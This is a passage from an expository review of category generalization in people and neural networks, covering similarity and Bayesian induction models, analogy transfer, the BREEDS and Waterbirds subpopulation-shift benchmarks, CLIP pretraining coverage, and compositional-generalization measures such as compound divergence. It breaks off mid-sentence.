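Xu and Tenenbaum built the tree for the real data by clustering people's similarity ratings. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' choices, which rose to 0.99 when they made everyday categories such as "dog" ten times more plausible in advance. The fit is less impressive than these correlations suggest, because the model had only twelve averages to match and they had tuned the factor of ten to those averages. The similarity ratings also came from the same adults, who gave them after the naming task and were told to rate the objects by whatever had mattered to them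 in that task.

Sanjana and Tenenbaum tested the approach on a harder case, the rankings of arguments about mammals that Osherson and colleagues had collected. They allowed a property to belong to two or three separate branches of the tree, with a penalty for each extra branch. If a property could belong to only one branch, cows and squirrels would support a conclusion about horses no better than chimps and squirrels do. Their model did slightly but consistently better than the similarity-coverage model. It did much worse when they replaced the tree built from people's ratings with the true evolutionary tree, or with one built from how words occur together in text.

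The calculation assumes that the examples are random draws from the category. If a shop sells only green peppers, three green ones from that shop are no coincidence and should not narrow the meaning. Medin and colleagues similarly predict that their own effects would weaken if people thought the premises came from an alphabetical list, because people would then read less into what the premises have in common. For the audit assistant, what a hundred examples from company accounts suggest depends on how the firm chose them. They suggest that the job is confined to accounts if the firm chose them to show the job's whole range, but not if accounts were simply what it had available.

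### Second repair: letting the examples reshape similarity

In *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2*, Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen still use similarity but let it change with the examples. For example, robins and crows have little in common with foxes, but robins and cardinals are both red, which might make one think of a fox.

Their model is a neural network that learned about 293 objects and 385 features, such as "can fly" and "is found in zoos". In each round of training, the researchers picked a feature and showed the network two objects that have it, such as a zebra and an elephant. The network had to name the feature and decide whether other objects, such as a lion and a rat, belonged with them. After 500,000 rounds, it could handle a new argument as follows:

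1. It averages its internal representations of the premises.
2. From the average, it infers a context, meaning which features probably matter here.
3. The context changes how it represents the animal in the conclusion, giving more weight to those features.
4. It outputs how well that animal fits with the premises.

The network predicted people's ratings of 1,067 arguments from earlier studies about as well as the similarity-coverage model did. Giallanza and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on cases where the two models make different predictions.

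In the first, 29 people chose between pairs of arguments such as "robins, therefore bees" and "robins and spiders, therefore bees". Spiders are more like bees than robins are, so the similarity-coverage model predicts that people will find the second argument stronger. But robins and bees both fly, and adding spiders makes flying seem irrelevant. The median participant chose the argument without spiders 85% of the time.

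In the second experiment, 50 people learned that a category includes, say, hamsters and goldfish, and chose whether it was more likely to include parrots or swordfish. The median participant chose the option with the shared feature, in this case being a pet, 84% of the time. GPT-4 did so 71% of the time, although in the first experiment it almost always preferred the argument with more premises.

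These experiments show that people can ignore the usual categories when the examples suggest a different grouping. They don't measure how often this happens, because for the first experiment Giallanza and colleagues chose arguments on which the models disagreed.

### What each repair leaves out

The Bayesian model explains why the number of examples matters, since each additional green pepper makes it less likely that the examples are all green peppers by chance. Giallanza's network has no obvious way to account for this because it averages its premises, and the average of three identical peppers is the same as one pepper. It does narrow its inferences when the examples are similar but distinct, such as brown bears and grizzly bears.

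On the other hand, the network can group hamsters with goldfish and parrots, whereas a tree of animal species has no branch for pets. If a researcher added "pets" to the Bayesian model's list of categories, it would probably make the same choice as people. But the researcher would have to think of adding it, while the network learned from its training which features can matter. Giallanza and colleagues did not include the Bayesian model in these comparisons, so we can't tell from their results which account is better.

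Neither model, as built, explains the fishermen's answers. Both take the animals as input but not the property, so they would give the same answer whether the question named a "disease" or just a "property". Neither represents who eats whom. A Bayesian model could use a food web instead of a tree, but the forecaster would need to know when to switch.

This flexibility is a problem for predicting generalization. Medin, Gentner and Goldstone report a common charge that similarity is "just too flexible" to explain concepts. If researchers can choose the relevant kind of similarity after seeing the answer, they can use it to explain any result. Medin and colleagues point out that the similarity-coverage model is relatively safe from this charge, because researchers can collect the similarity ratings in a separate task. Measuring similarity in a setting closer to the inference should give better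 predictions, but it also makes the explanation more circular. In a fair test, researchers would fix the measure, including the rule for how context changes it, before looking at the new cases.

### Shared relations that people fail to notice

Being red or being a pet is a feature of each animal on its own. Analogies depend on shared relations instead, and people find them harder to notice.

The best-known experiments on this use a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In experiments first published in 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read a story about a general attacking a fortress before trying the puzzle. A large force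 would set off mines on the roads to the fortress, so the general sends small groups along different roads to arrive together.

About 10% of students found the solution to the tumour problem without the story. About 30% found it after reading the story, and about 75% did once they were told the story might help. Most of the students who missed the connection could therefore use the story, but they hadn't thought of a military story while working on a medical problem.

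According to Gentner's structure-mapping theory, once the students have both situations in mind, they have to match each part of one to a single part of the other. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the roads to the paths through the body. The theory also proposes that people prefer to match whole systems of connected relations over isolated ones. Here the connection is causal. Full force along one path does damage on the way, so the attacker divides the force and brings it together at the target.

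Finding the right story in memory is a separate step that depends much more on surface resemblance, and the hint makes that step unnecessary. Someone who fails to transfer a lesson may therefore have learned it but not recalled it when it was needed. Giving them a reminder is one way to find out.

Comparing examples can reduce the need for a hint. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak gave students two stories with the same solution and asked how they were alike. These students were more likely to solve the tumour problem without a hint, especially if they had described the shared principle well. When the stories differ in their surface details, it is easier to see which parts are incidental.

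Some researchers doubt that people miss structural parallels as often outside the laboratory. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked people to produce their own analogies for a political argument about public deficits, and most of the analogies came from outside politics and finance. But such a study counts only the analogies people produce, not the useful ones they fail to recall. Trench and Minervino's film experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew that everyone had seen the relevant film. People still often missed a parallel that was only structural.

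## New members of a known category: benchmarks of subpopulation and hierarchy shift

Researchers who train an image classifier from scratch know every picture it has seen, whereas psychologists seldom know everything their subjects have seen. They can also leave whole kinds of animal out of the training data, which lets them test directly whether the classifier extends a category to new members. For example, they can test whether a network that learned "bear" from brown bears and black bears also applies it to polar bears.

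### How BREEDS holds out subclasses

The best-known benchmark of this kind is BREEDS, which Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry published in 2020. They built it from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 narrow classes, such as "tabby cat" and "school bus". The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The procedure has four steps:

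1. Repair the hierarchy. WordNet groups things by meaning, so objects that look nothing alike can share a parent, and two categories at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth. The researchers rearranged it by hand so that neighbours look alike and depth reflects how specific a category is.
2. Choose a depth. Categories near the top are broad, like "mammal", and lower ones are narrower, like "bear".
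3. Form the superclasses. Take the categories at that depth, drop those with too few ImageNet classes beneath them, and keep the same number of subclasses in each of the rest.
4. Put half of each superclass's subclasses into training and the other half into the test. The network has to name only the superclass.

The same method works for any dataset with a class hierarchy, according to *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, a guide in the robustness software's documentation. The original BREEDS suite has four tasks.

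| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, appliance |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

For comparison, the benchmarks also test the network on new photographs of the training subclasses. If it does well on those and badly on the held-out subclasses, its poor performance is due to the unfamiliar subclasses rather than to the photographs being new.

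### Accuracy on unseen subclasses

Standard networks were roughly 30 percentage points less accurate on unseen subclasses than on seen ones. The drop was larger when the test subclasses came from different branches of the hierarchy than the training subclasses, and smaller when the two sets were closely related. Similarity therefore helps predict how well networks generalize, as it does for people, even when it is measured with a hand-edited dictionary.

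The researchers also checked that people could do the tasks. Annotators saw example pictures from two superclasses, without their names, and sorted new pictures between them. They did almost as well on subclasses missing from the examples as on those included. The comparison with the networks favors people, though, because most of them had seen subclasses such as polar bears before the experiment, and the networks had not.

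Training methods meant to make networks more robust helped little. The researchers tried adding noise, erasing patches, altering textures, and adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network. Some of these methods slightly improved accuracy on unseen subclasses in some tasks, but often reduced it on seen ones.

Retraining only the last layer on labelled images of the held-out subclasses helped more, recovering much of the lost accuracy but not all of it. The earlier layers of a classifier compute features of the image, and the last layer uses them to choose a category. Because the researchers kept the features fixed, the recovery implies that the networks had already learned many of the features they needed for the new animals, but not which category those features indicated.

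Newer architectures have not closed the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen subclasses. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained five architectures from scratch on two of the BREEDS tasks and on other datasets. On Living-17, AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 86.8% accuracy on seen subclasses to 53.8% on unseen ones. ConvNeXt-T, from 2022, fell almost as much, from 89.4% to 57.3%.

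Generative classifiers, which learn to generate images of each category and not just to tell the categories apart, may generalize better. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested ones based on diffusion models. They were more accurate on unseen subclasses than other classifiers with equal accuracy on seen ones. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17.

The drop in accuracy is hard to detect from the networks' confidence. ResNet-50, a widely used network, lost 32 points of accuracy on Living-17, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 84%. Su and colleagues compared the effect of unseen subclasses with that of blur, noise and other damage to the images. When the damage reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subclasses did, it reduced confidence by an average of 17.3 points, against 9.9 for the unseen subclasses.

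### Coverage predicts the size of the drop

The drop varies widely between categories. The table shows some of ResNet-50's results on one of the datasets, which has 25 superclasses with very unequal numbers of training subclasses.

| Superclass | Subclasses in training | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Primate | 12 | 94.7% | 62.0% |
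| Amphibian | 8 | 92.3% | 82.0% |
| Utensil | 5 | 80.7% | 34.7% |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% |

Random guessing would get 4%, so the network hardly recognized unseen big cats, though it got 96% on the seen ones. The dataset has a separate superclass for other cats, and the network may have put many of the unseen big cats there. Overconfidence on unseen subclasses tended to fall as the number of subclasses in training rose (rank correlation −0.82).

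Categories with more subclasses usually have more training images. To separate the two effects, Su and colleagues held the number of images per category fixed and varied how many subclasses they came from. Accuracy on unseen subclasses rose from 26.1% with one subclass to 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. This is good evidence that variety itself helps, as we would expect from the coverage term of the similarity-coverage model.

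The number of subclasses is only a rough measure of coverage, and it doesn't identify which categories will fail. Amphibians held up much better than primates despite having fewer subclasses. The spread of the training examples in the network's own features would be a more direct measure, but it had no predictive value.

Distance in those features was no more useful for spotting the new animals. Su and colleagues measured how far each image lay from the nearest category average, expecting unseen subclasses to lie further away than familiar ones. In networks trained from scratch, they lay slightly closer on all four datasets tested, probably because a network trained only on the superclass discards the differences between subclasses, so its features for a new subclass resemble those for the old ones. This complicates the advice to measure similarity from a model's activations, because a model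 can have similar activations for two things and still put one of them in the wrong category.

### Core features, attributes and labels

Holding out a subclass is only one way for a category's make-up to change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe several within a single framework. They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features, which are what makes a thing belong to its category, and attributes $a$, which can vary without changing the category. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of label $y$ into three factors:

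$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core features}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute bias}} \times \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{label bias}}$$

The first factor measures how strongly the core features indicate the label, and the framework assumes it stays the same between training and test. The second measures how much the attribute adds to the evidence for the label, given the core features. The third is how common the label is.

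The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The label is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the attribute is the background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

If a network has learned these proportions perfectly and has to classify a photo of a duck in a field, the background counts heavily against the right answer. About 5% of the training waterbirds have a land background, compared with 95% of the landbirds, so the attribute factor favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. Landbirds are also 3.3 times as common, so the attribute factor multiplied by the label factor favours "landbird" by about 62 to 1. The network will classify the duck correctly only if the bird's own features favour "waterbird" by more than that. This weighting would be sensible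 if deployment had the same proportions as training, but it causes errors if ducks appear in fields as often as on ponds.

Yang and colleagues define four basic shifts, and a real dataset can contain several at once:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test, as land backgrounds go with landbirds.
- In attribute imbalance, some attributes are much rarer than others in training but not in the test. A set of chest X-rays might include few from one group of patients.
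- In class imbalance, some labels are much rarer than others in training but not in the test, as waterbirds are overall.
- In attribute generalization, some attributes never occur in training but do occur in the test. Yang and colleagues put Living-17 here, treating the subclass as the attribute.

### Why absent attributes stayed hard

Yang and colleagues then trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They scored each model by its accuracy on its worst group, because a model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on one group. Many of the algorithms rebalance the data, for example by showing the network rare groups more often.

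The algorithms worked against spurious correlations and class imbalance. On Waterbirds, ordinary training got 69.1% accuracy on the worst group, and a method that retrains the last layer on balanced data got 89.0%. On the worst category in Living-17, the same method got 26.3%, slightly below the 27.7% of ordinary training, and the best algorithm got only 33.1%.

A further experiment rebalanced the data for either the features or the last layer. The table gives the resulting change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training.

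| Shift | Rebalancing for the features | Rebalancing for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The last row is unsurprising because rebalancing only gives more weight to examples already in the training set, so it can't help a group with no examples. In the formula, the attribute factor becomes zero divided by zero for an attribute that never occurs in training, so the training data don't determine the factor's value.

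This is compatible with BREEDS, where retraining the last layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. BREEDS retrained the layer on labelled examples of the new subclasses, while Yang and colleagues had only examples of the old ones. The useful features may well be present in both cases, but examples of the new subclasses are needed to show which category those features belong to.

The framework also fits new subclasses less well than it fits backgrounds. A duck keeps the same features when someone pastes it onto a field, so we can reasonably call the background an attribute and hold the core features fixed. A polar bear differs from a brown bear in colour, head shape and surroundings. To decide which of these differences are attributes, we would have to know what makes something a bear, which is what the network was supposed to learn.

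Developers often decide when to stop training by keeping the version of a model with the best overall accuracy on a validation set. On six of the datasets, the version chosen this way had worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below that of the best version available. Choosing the version with the best accuracy on its worst category reduced the gap to 1.8 points, and developers can do this without knowing what the hidden groups are.

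### Distance in a class hierarchy

BREEDS used the hierarchy to measure how far the test subclasses are from the training ones. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, used it to measure how bad a model's mistakes are. For the right class $y$ and a wrong prediction $y'$, the distance is

$$D(y', y) = f(y) - f(N(y, y'))$$

where $N$ is the lowest category that contains both classes and $f$ says how specific a category is, for example by its depth in the hierarchy. Suppose "cat" is at depth 6, "carnivore" at depth 4 and "object" at depth 1. Mistaking a cat for a dog then has a distance of 2, since both are carnivores, and mistaking it for a car has a distance of 5. A model's score is the average over its mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

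A model's mistakes can show which features it relies on. A model that recognizes ostriches by their long necks and legs will sometimes confuse them with cranes. One that relies on the grass behind them will sometimes confuse them with lions, and will have more trouble than the first model with a sketch of an ostrich, which has no grass.

Shi and colleagues tested this with 36 models trained on ImageNet's labels and 39 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between each measure on ordinary ImageNet and accuracy on five other test sets.

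| Test set | What is different | Accuracy on ImageNet | Distance of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs, collected in much the same way | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and other renditions | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.52 | 0.96 |

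On the four harder test sets, the distance of mistakes was a much better predictor. It still worked, though somewhat less well, when Shi and colleagues replaced WordNet with hierarchies built by clustering the models' own features.

However, the comparison favors the new measure more than it appears to. Within either family of models, accuracy on ImageNet was already a good predictor on most of these test sets. It failed across all 75 models because vision-language models do better on unusual images than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. A ResNet-50 trained on labels got 73.3% on ImageNet and 31.6% on ObjectNet, while a vision-language model with a similar network got 57.9% and 39.8%. Any measure that separates the two families would benefit from this difference. The test sets also change the style or setting of known classes without introducing new subclasses, so the result does not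 show that distance between training and test categories predicts accuracy. The evidence for that comes from the different ways of dividing the subclasses in BREEDS.

### What is still unseen after pretraining?

Most of these results come from models with small, known training sets. Developers now usually start from a model that has already been trained on a vast collection of images and text from the web, a stage called pretraining. The best-studied example is CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021 that learned to match images with captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the candidate categories, without having been trained specifically to sort images into those categories. Shi and colleagues point out that ImageNet itself may not count as familiar data for CLIP, because nobody outside its developer knows exactly what it was trained on.

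This makes improvements hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with larger and more diverse pretraining sets. Those sets may have produced better features, or they may have contained more examples of the groups that the later training lacked. Su and colleagues avoided this problem in one comparison by using a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and testing it on unseen subclasses from outside those classes. Pretraining reduced the accuracy gap only from 30.3 points to 28.0, but it did make the unseen subclasses easier to detect as new and reduced the network's overconfidence on them.

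The second explanation accounts for a good part of CLIP's apparent robustness to changes of style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP trained only on the natural photographs from a large public set of captioned images did significantly worse on drawings, paintings and other renditions than CLIP trained on an equally large sample that included renditions. This was true at every scale tested. But *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found in controlled experiments that CLIP needed a diverse range of styles in training before it could handle one that was truly absent.

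Web-scale collections include almost everything people photograph, so some researchers ask how rare a case is instead of whether it is new. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) counted how often captions in a set of 400 million images mention different kinds of attribute, such as colours and textures. Versions of CLIP trained on that set were generally better at recognizing the kinds mentioned more often. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) studied pairs of concepts, measuring how much more often the two appear together in the pretraining captions than chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy on synthetic images of the pairs had a correlation of 0.97 with this measure, and the accuracy gap between the most and least strongly associated 5% of pairs was 14%.

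In Yang and colleagues' terms, this turns attribute generalization into severe attribute imbalance, which isn't necessarily much easier. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a small version of CLIP on fruit in unusual colours. Its accuracy fell from 81.0% on the standard test photographs to 51.3% on these. It tended to confuse a yellow eggplant with other yellow things, such as a lemon. The drop is about as large as the one in BREEDS, although CLIP had probably seen a few yellow eggplants. Extra robustness training does not look like a reliable fix here either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models on naturally difficult images, found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most cases.

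Researchers can also withhold information only in the last stage of training, where they control the data. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected an image network that had never trained on text to a language model that had never trained on images. They kept both fixed and trained only a small network between them, using questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" In the strictest version, the questions mentioned none of 53 broader categories, such as "bird". The combined model could still tell better than chance whether a new image contained a bird.

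This reverses the BREEDS task, since the members are familiar and the category is new. The category was new only to the small network in the middle, because the language model had already learned from text that parrots are birds. Even so, the model performed at chance on the broader categories when Xu and colleagues scrambled the labels so that "cardinal" went with pictures of hummus and "parrot" with pictures of bandages. It generalized again when they scrambled labels only within a category, so that "cardinal" went with eagles. The model could apply "bird" to the images only if the pictures it had learned to match with bird names looked alike.

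To find cases that were also missing from pretraining, one can look for things that nobody has put on the web. *TerraIncognita* (2025) is a benchmark of insects that researchers caught in light traps and experts examined. It includes species with few or no public photographs, and *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) notes that many of these species may be new to science. The models have to give the order, family, genus and species, and answer "Unknown" where they can't be sure. This task is close to the BREEDS question, since a new species of beetle still belongs to a known category.

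Results on familiar organisms are less useful for predicting accuracy on new ones. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) ranked 20 models on each of ten groups of organisms. The rankings for any two groups had a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.98, except in pairs that included gymnosperms (mostly conifers), where it was only about 0.4. A model that classifies birds better than another will therefore probably classify fish better too. But a ranking doesn't show how much accuracy either model would lose on species missing from its training.

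Su and colleagues list how large vision-language models behave on unseen subclasses as an open question, and no published study appears to have repeated the BREEDS test on a frontier model with the subclasses removed from its pretraining. Even a species new to science usually has relatives that people have photographed thousands of times. How new the species is to a model depends on how close those relatives are and how many of them were in the pretraining data, which outsiders can't determine without access to that data. The same difficulty applies to the audit assistant, because the firm knows that its own examples contained no hospital logs, but the underlying language model was almost certainly trained on some.

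## Familiar parts in new combinations and under new rules

A polar bear is new to a network trained only on brown and black bears. In other cases, all the parts appeared in training and only their combination is new. This happens when the audit assistant finds its own error in a client's accounts, since the errors in its training were always someone else's.

Researchers call success in such cases compositional generalization. To test it, they have to measure separately how new an arrangement is and how new its parts are.

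### Atom and compound divergence

The best-known measure is the work of Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They break each example into atoms, which are its basic elements, and compounds, which are combinations of atoms. They then compare how often each one occurs in training and in the test. If item $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the training data and $q_k$ of the test data, the Chernoff coefficient measures how alike the two distributions are:

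$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no items in common. Divergence is 1 minus this coefficient, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds:

$$D_{\text{atom}} = 1 - C_{0.5}, \qquad D_{\text{compound}} = 1 - C_{0.1}$$

Suppose the examples are coloured shapes, so the atoms are two colours and two shapes, and the compounds are the four coloured shapes.

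| | Red cross | Black diamond | Red diamond | Black cross | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1, training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Split 1, test | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Split 2, training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Split 2, test | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.07 |

In each split, half of the shapes are red and half are crosses in both training and test, so atom divergence is 0. In the first split, no compound appears in both training and test, so every term of the sum is zero and compound divergence is 1.

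In the second split, the common compounds in training are the rare ones in the test, yet compound divergence is only 0.07. The coefficient is 2 × 0.4^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 2 × 0.1^0.1 × 0.4^0.9, or about 0.93. Raising the training shares to the power 0.1 makes them nearly equal (0.4 becomes 0.91 and 0.1 becomes 0.79), but a share of zero stays zero. The measure therefore depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, which is why Keysers and colleagues chose such a small α. With α = 0.5, the divergence would have been 0.20.

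Even compounds that are very rare in the training data greatly reduce compound divergence. If red diamonds and black crosses made up the whole test but only 1% of the training data, compound divergence would be 0.37.

### Accuracy as compound divergence rises

Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 English questions that they generated from 443 rules. A system has to translate each question, such as "Which costume designer of [E.T.] married [Mannequin]'s cinematographer?", into a database query. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are groups of rules that combine in a question. They replaced the names with placeholders so that no system could fail just because a film's name was missing from its training data.

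A program then assigned the questions one at a time to the training or test set, keeping the split close to a target divergence. Across the splits, atom divergence never exceeded 0.02, while compound divergence rose in steps of 0.1 to about 0.7. The researchers did the same with SCAN, an older and simpler dataset of navigation commands such as "turn left twice and jump". They trained three kinds of network from scratch on each split.

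| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Between these extremes, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. On SCAN it stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, but on CFQ the networks had no such range. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, compared with 11% to 22% for the difference in length between training and test examples. The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question. For example, when the question was who "executive produced and edited" some films, the best network's output covered only who edited them.

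Length affected accuracy in a way that compound divergence did not capture. One split put all the long queries in the test set, and accuracy on it was lower than its compound divergence would suggest.

This is a strong result for a forecaster, since one number computed from the data alone predicted how well three different networks would do. According to *-CFQ* (2020), later work found the same negative correlation in networks designed specifically for composition.

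### When accuracy rises with divergence

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) kept the test fixed, changed the variety of the training data, and found the opposite correlation.

Moisio and colleagues' main task comes from COGS, a dataset in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but as subjects in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned"). In earlier studies, small Transformers almost always failed at this, and some researchers concluded that the architecture is bad at new structures. Moisio and colleagues suspected that the networks had seen too few kinds of noun phrase to learn that any noun phrase can be a subject or an object. They added other kinds to the training data step by step, but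 never added the kind being tested.

| Added to training (each row keeps the rows above) | Example of the addition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1.7% |
| Participle phrases in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% |
| Participle phrases in objects | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | a small mouse that walked | 55.4% |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% |
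| Verb tenses | will walk | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | dogs "a1" a bone | 92.4% |

The first row already includes 60% more sentences than the original dataset, made by putting new words into the old structures. These extra sentences did not help, so the later gains came from variety rather than quantity. New tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and their effect was well within the variation between training runs.

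In a second experiment, Moisio and colleagues built 120 versions of SCAN, nearly all about the same size. They held out a verb, a type of phrase or a type of sentence, and added up to 90 invented items of the same kind. Accuracy rose from 0–3% to 60–90%. It also rose with compound divergence (correlations of 0.94 for verbs, 0.96 for phrases and 0.89 for sentences).

The coloured shapes show how this can happen. If we replace half of the training data in the second split with green and blue crosses and diamonds, the learner has more evidence that any colour can go with any shape. But compound divergence rises from 0.07 to 0.14, because the new items never appear in the test and they reduce the share of the training data made up of items that do.

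Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of difficulty. That seems right, but their results conflict with the earlier ones less than the opposite correlations suggest. Atom divergence also rose in their experiments, whereas Keysers and colleagues deliberately kept it close to zero. It rises in the example too, from 0 to 0.15, because green and blue are absent from the test. Compound divergence can still rank different ways of splitting one dataset, but it is a poor way to compare training sets that differ in variety.

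More variety can lower accuracy when the amount of training data is fixed. Accuracy on the held-out verb was 93% with 90 extra verbs in training, but fell to 76% when 90 extra types of phrase took up part of the same dataset.

Image generators show a similar effect. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained them on four shapes in eight colours, with 5,000 to 15,000 images. Training on more of the 32 combinations helped the generators draw the missing ones correctly more than training on more images of each combination did. The coverage term in the similarity-coverage model gives spread-out examples the same advantage, but for animals instead of combinations.

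### Puzzles that hold out a rule

The combinations so far join words, phrases or colours, but in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) tested new combinations of the parts of a rule. They generated over a million puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which one picture is missing from a three-by-three grid. The network picks the missing picture from eight choices, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

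Each puzzle contains between one and four rules, and each rule is a triple of a relation, an object and an attribute:

- The relation can be a progression, one of three logical relations (AND, OR and XOR), or "consistent union", in which the three pictures in a row contain items from one common set.
- The object is either the shapes or the lines in the pictures.
- The attribute is size, type, colour, position or number.

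In a puzzle with the triple (progression, shape, number), for example, the number of shapes increases along the rows or columns. There are 29 possible triples. Barrett and colleagues held out something different in each version of the dataset and tested their best network on each version. The table compares its accuracy on new puzzles of the kind it was trained on with its accuracy on the held-out kind. The last column is for a network that was also trained to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle.

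| Held out of training | Training kind | Held-out kind | Held-out kind, with naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Every other shade and size | 79.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| 4 of 20 pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| 40 of 400 pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| 7 of 29 triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| All rules about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
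| All rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| The upper half of the shades and sizes | 69.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing scores between rows, because the puzzles may differ in difficulty. The drop in accuracy from each change is safer to compare. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when two familiar rules first appeared together, and by 44 when the network had to put together a new rule from a familiar relation, object and attribute. Requiring the network to name the parts helped a lot with new pairs of rules but hardly at all with new rules.

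Barrett and colleagues argue that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes, though they did not run a controlled comparison with people. Their network did no better than chance on rules about the colour of shapes, even though its training included rules about colour and rules about shapes.

In the last row, the rules are all familiar and only the shades and sizes are new, yet the network's performance dropped the most. It may not have been able to perceive shades outside the range it had seen. A forecaster who looked only at abstract structure would have expected it to do well here. A large enough gap in either abstract structure or perceptual features made this network fail.

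### The coverage principle

Compound divergence is a single number for a whole test set, so it can't be used to identify which new cases a learner could work out from the training data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give a condition that identifies these cases input by input. They first called it the coverage principle. Their "coverage" differs from coverage in the similarity-coverage model because an input is either inside it or outside it.

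Suppose a system answers questions made of a film, a role and a fact, such as "*Inception*, director, birthplace". It has to identify the person from the film and role, then find the fact about that person. *Inception* and *Dunkirk* have the same director, but the system isn't told this. It can infer it from questions about birthplace and spouse, which have the same answers for both films' directors. If it has also seen the nationality of *Inception*'s director, it can then work out the nationality of *Dunkirk*'s.

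For a set of training inputs $D$, the exact condition has three steps:

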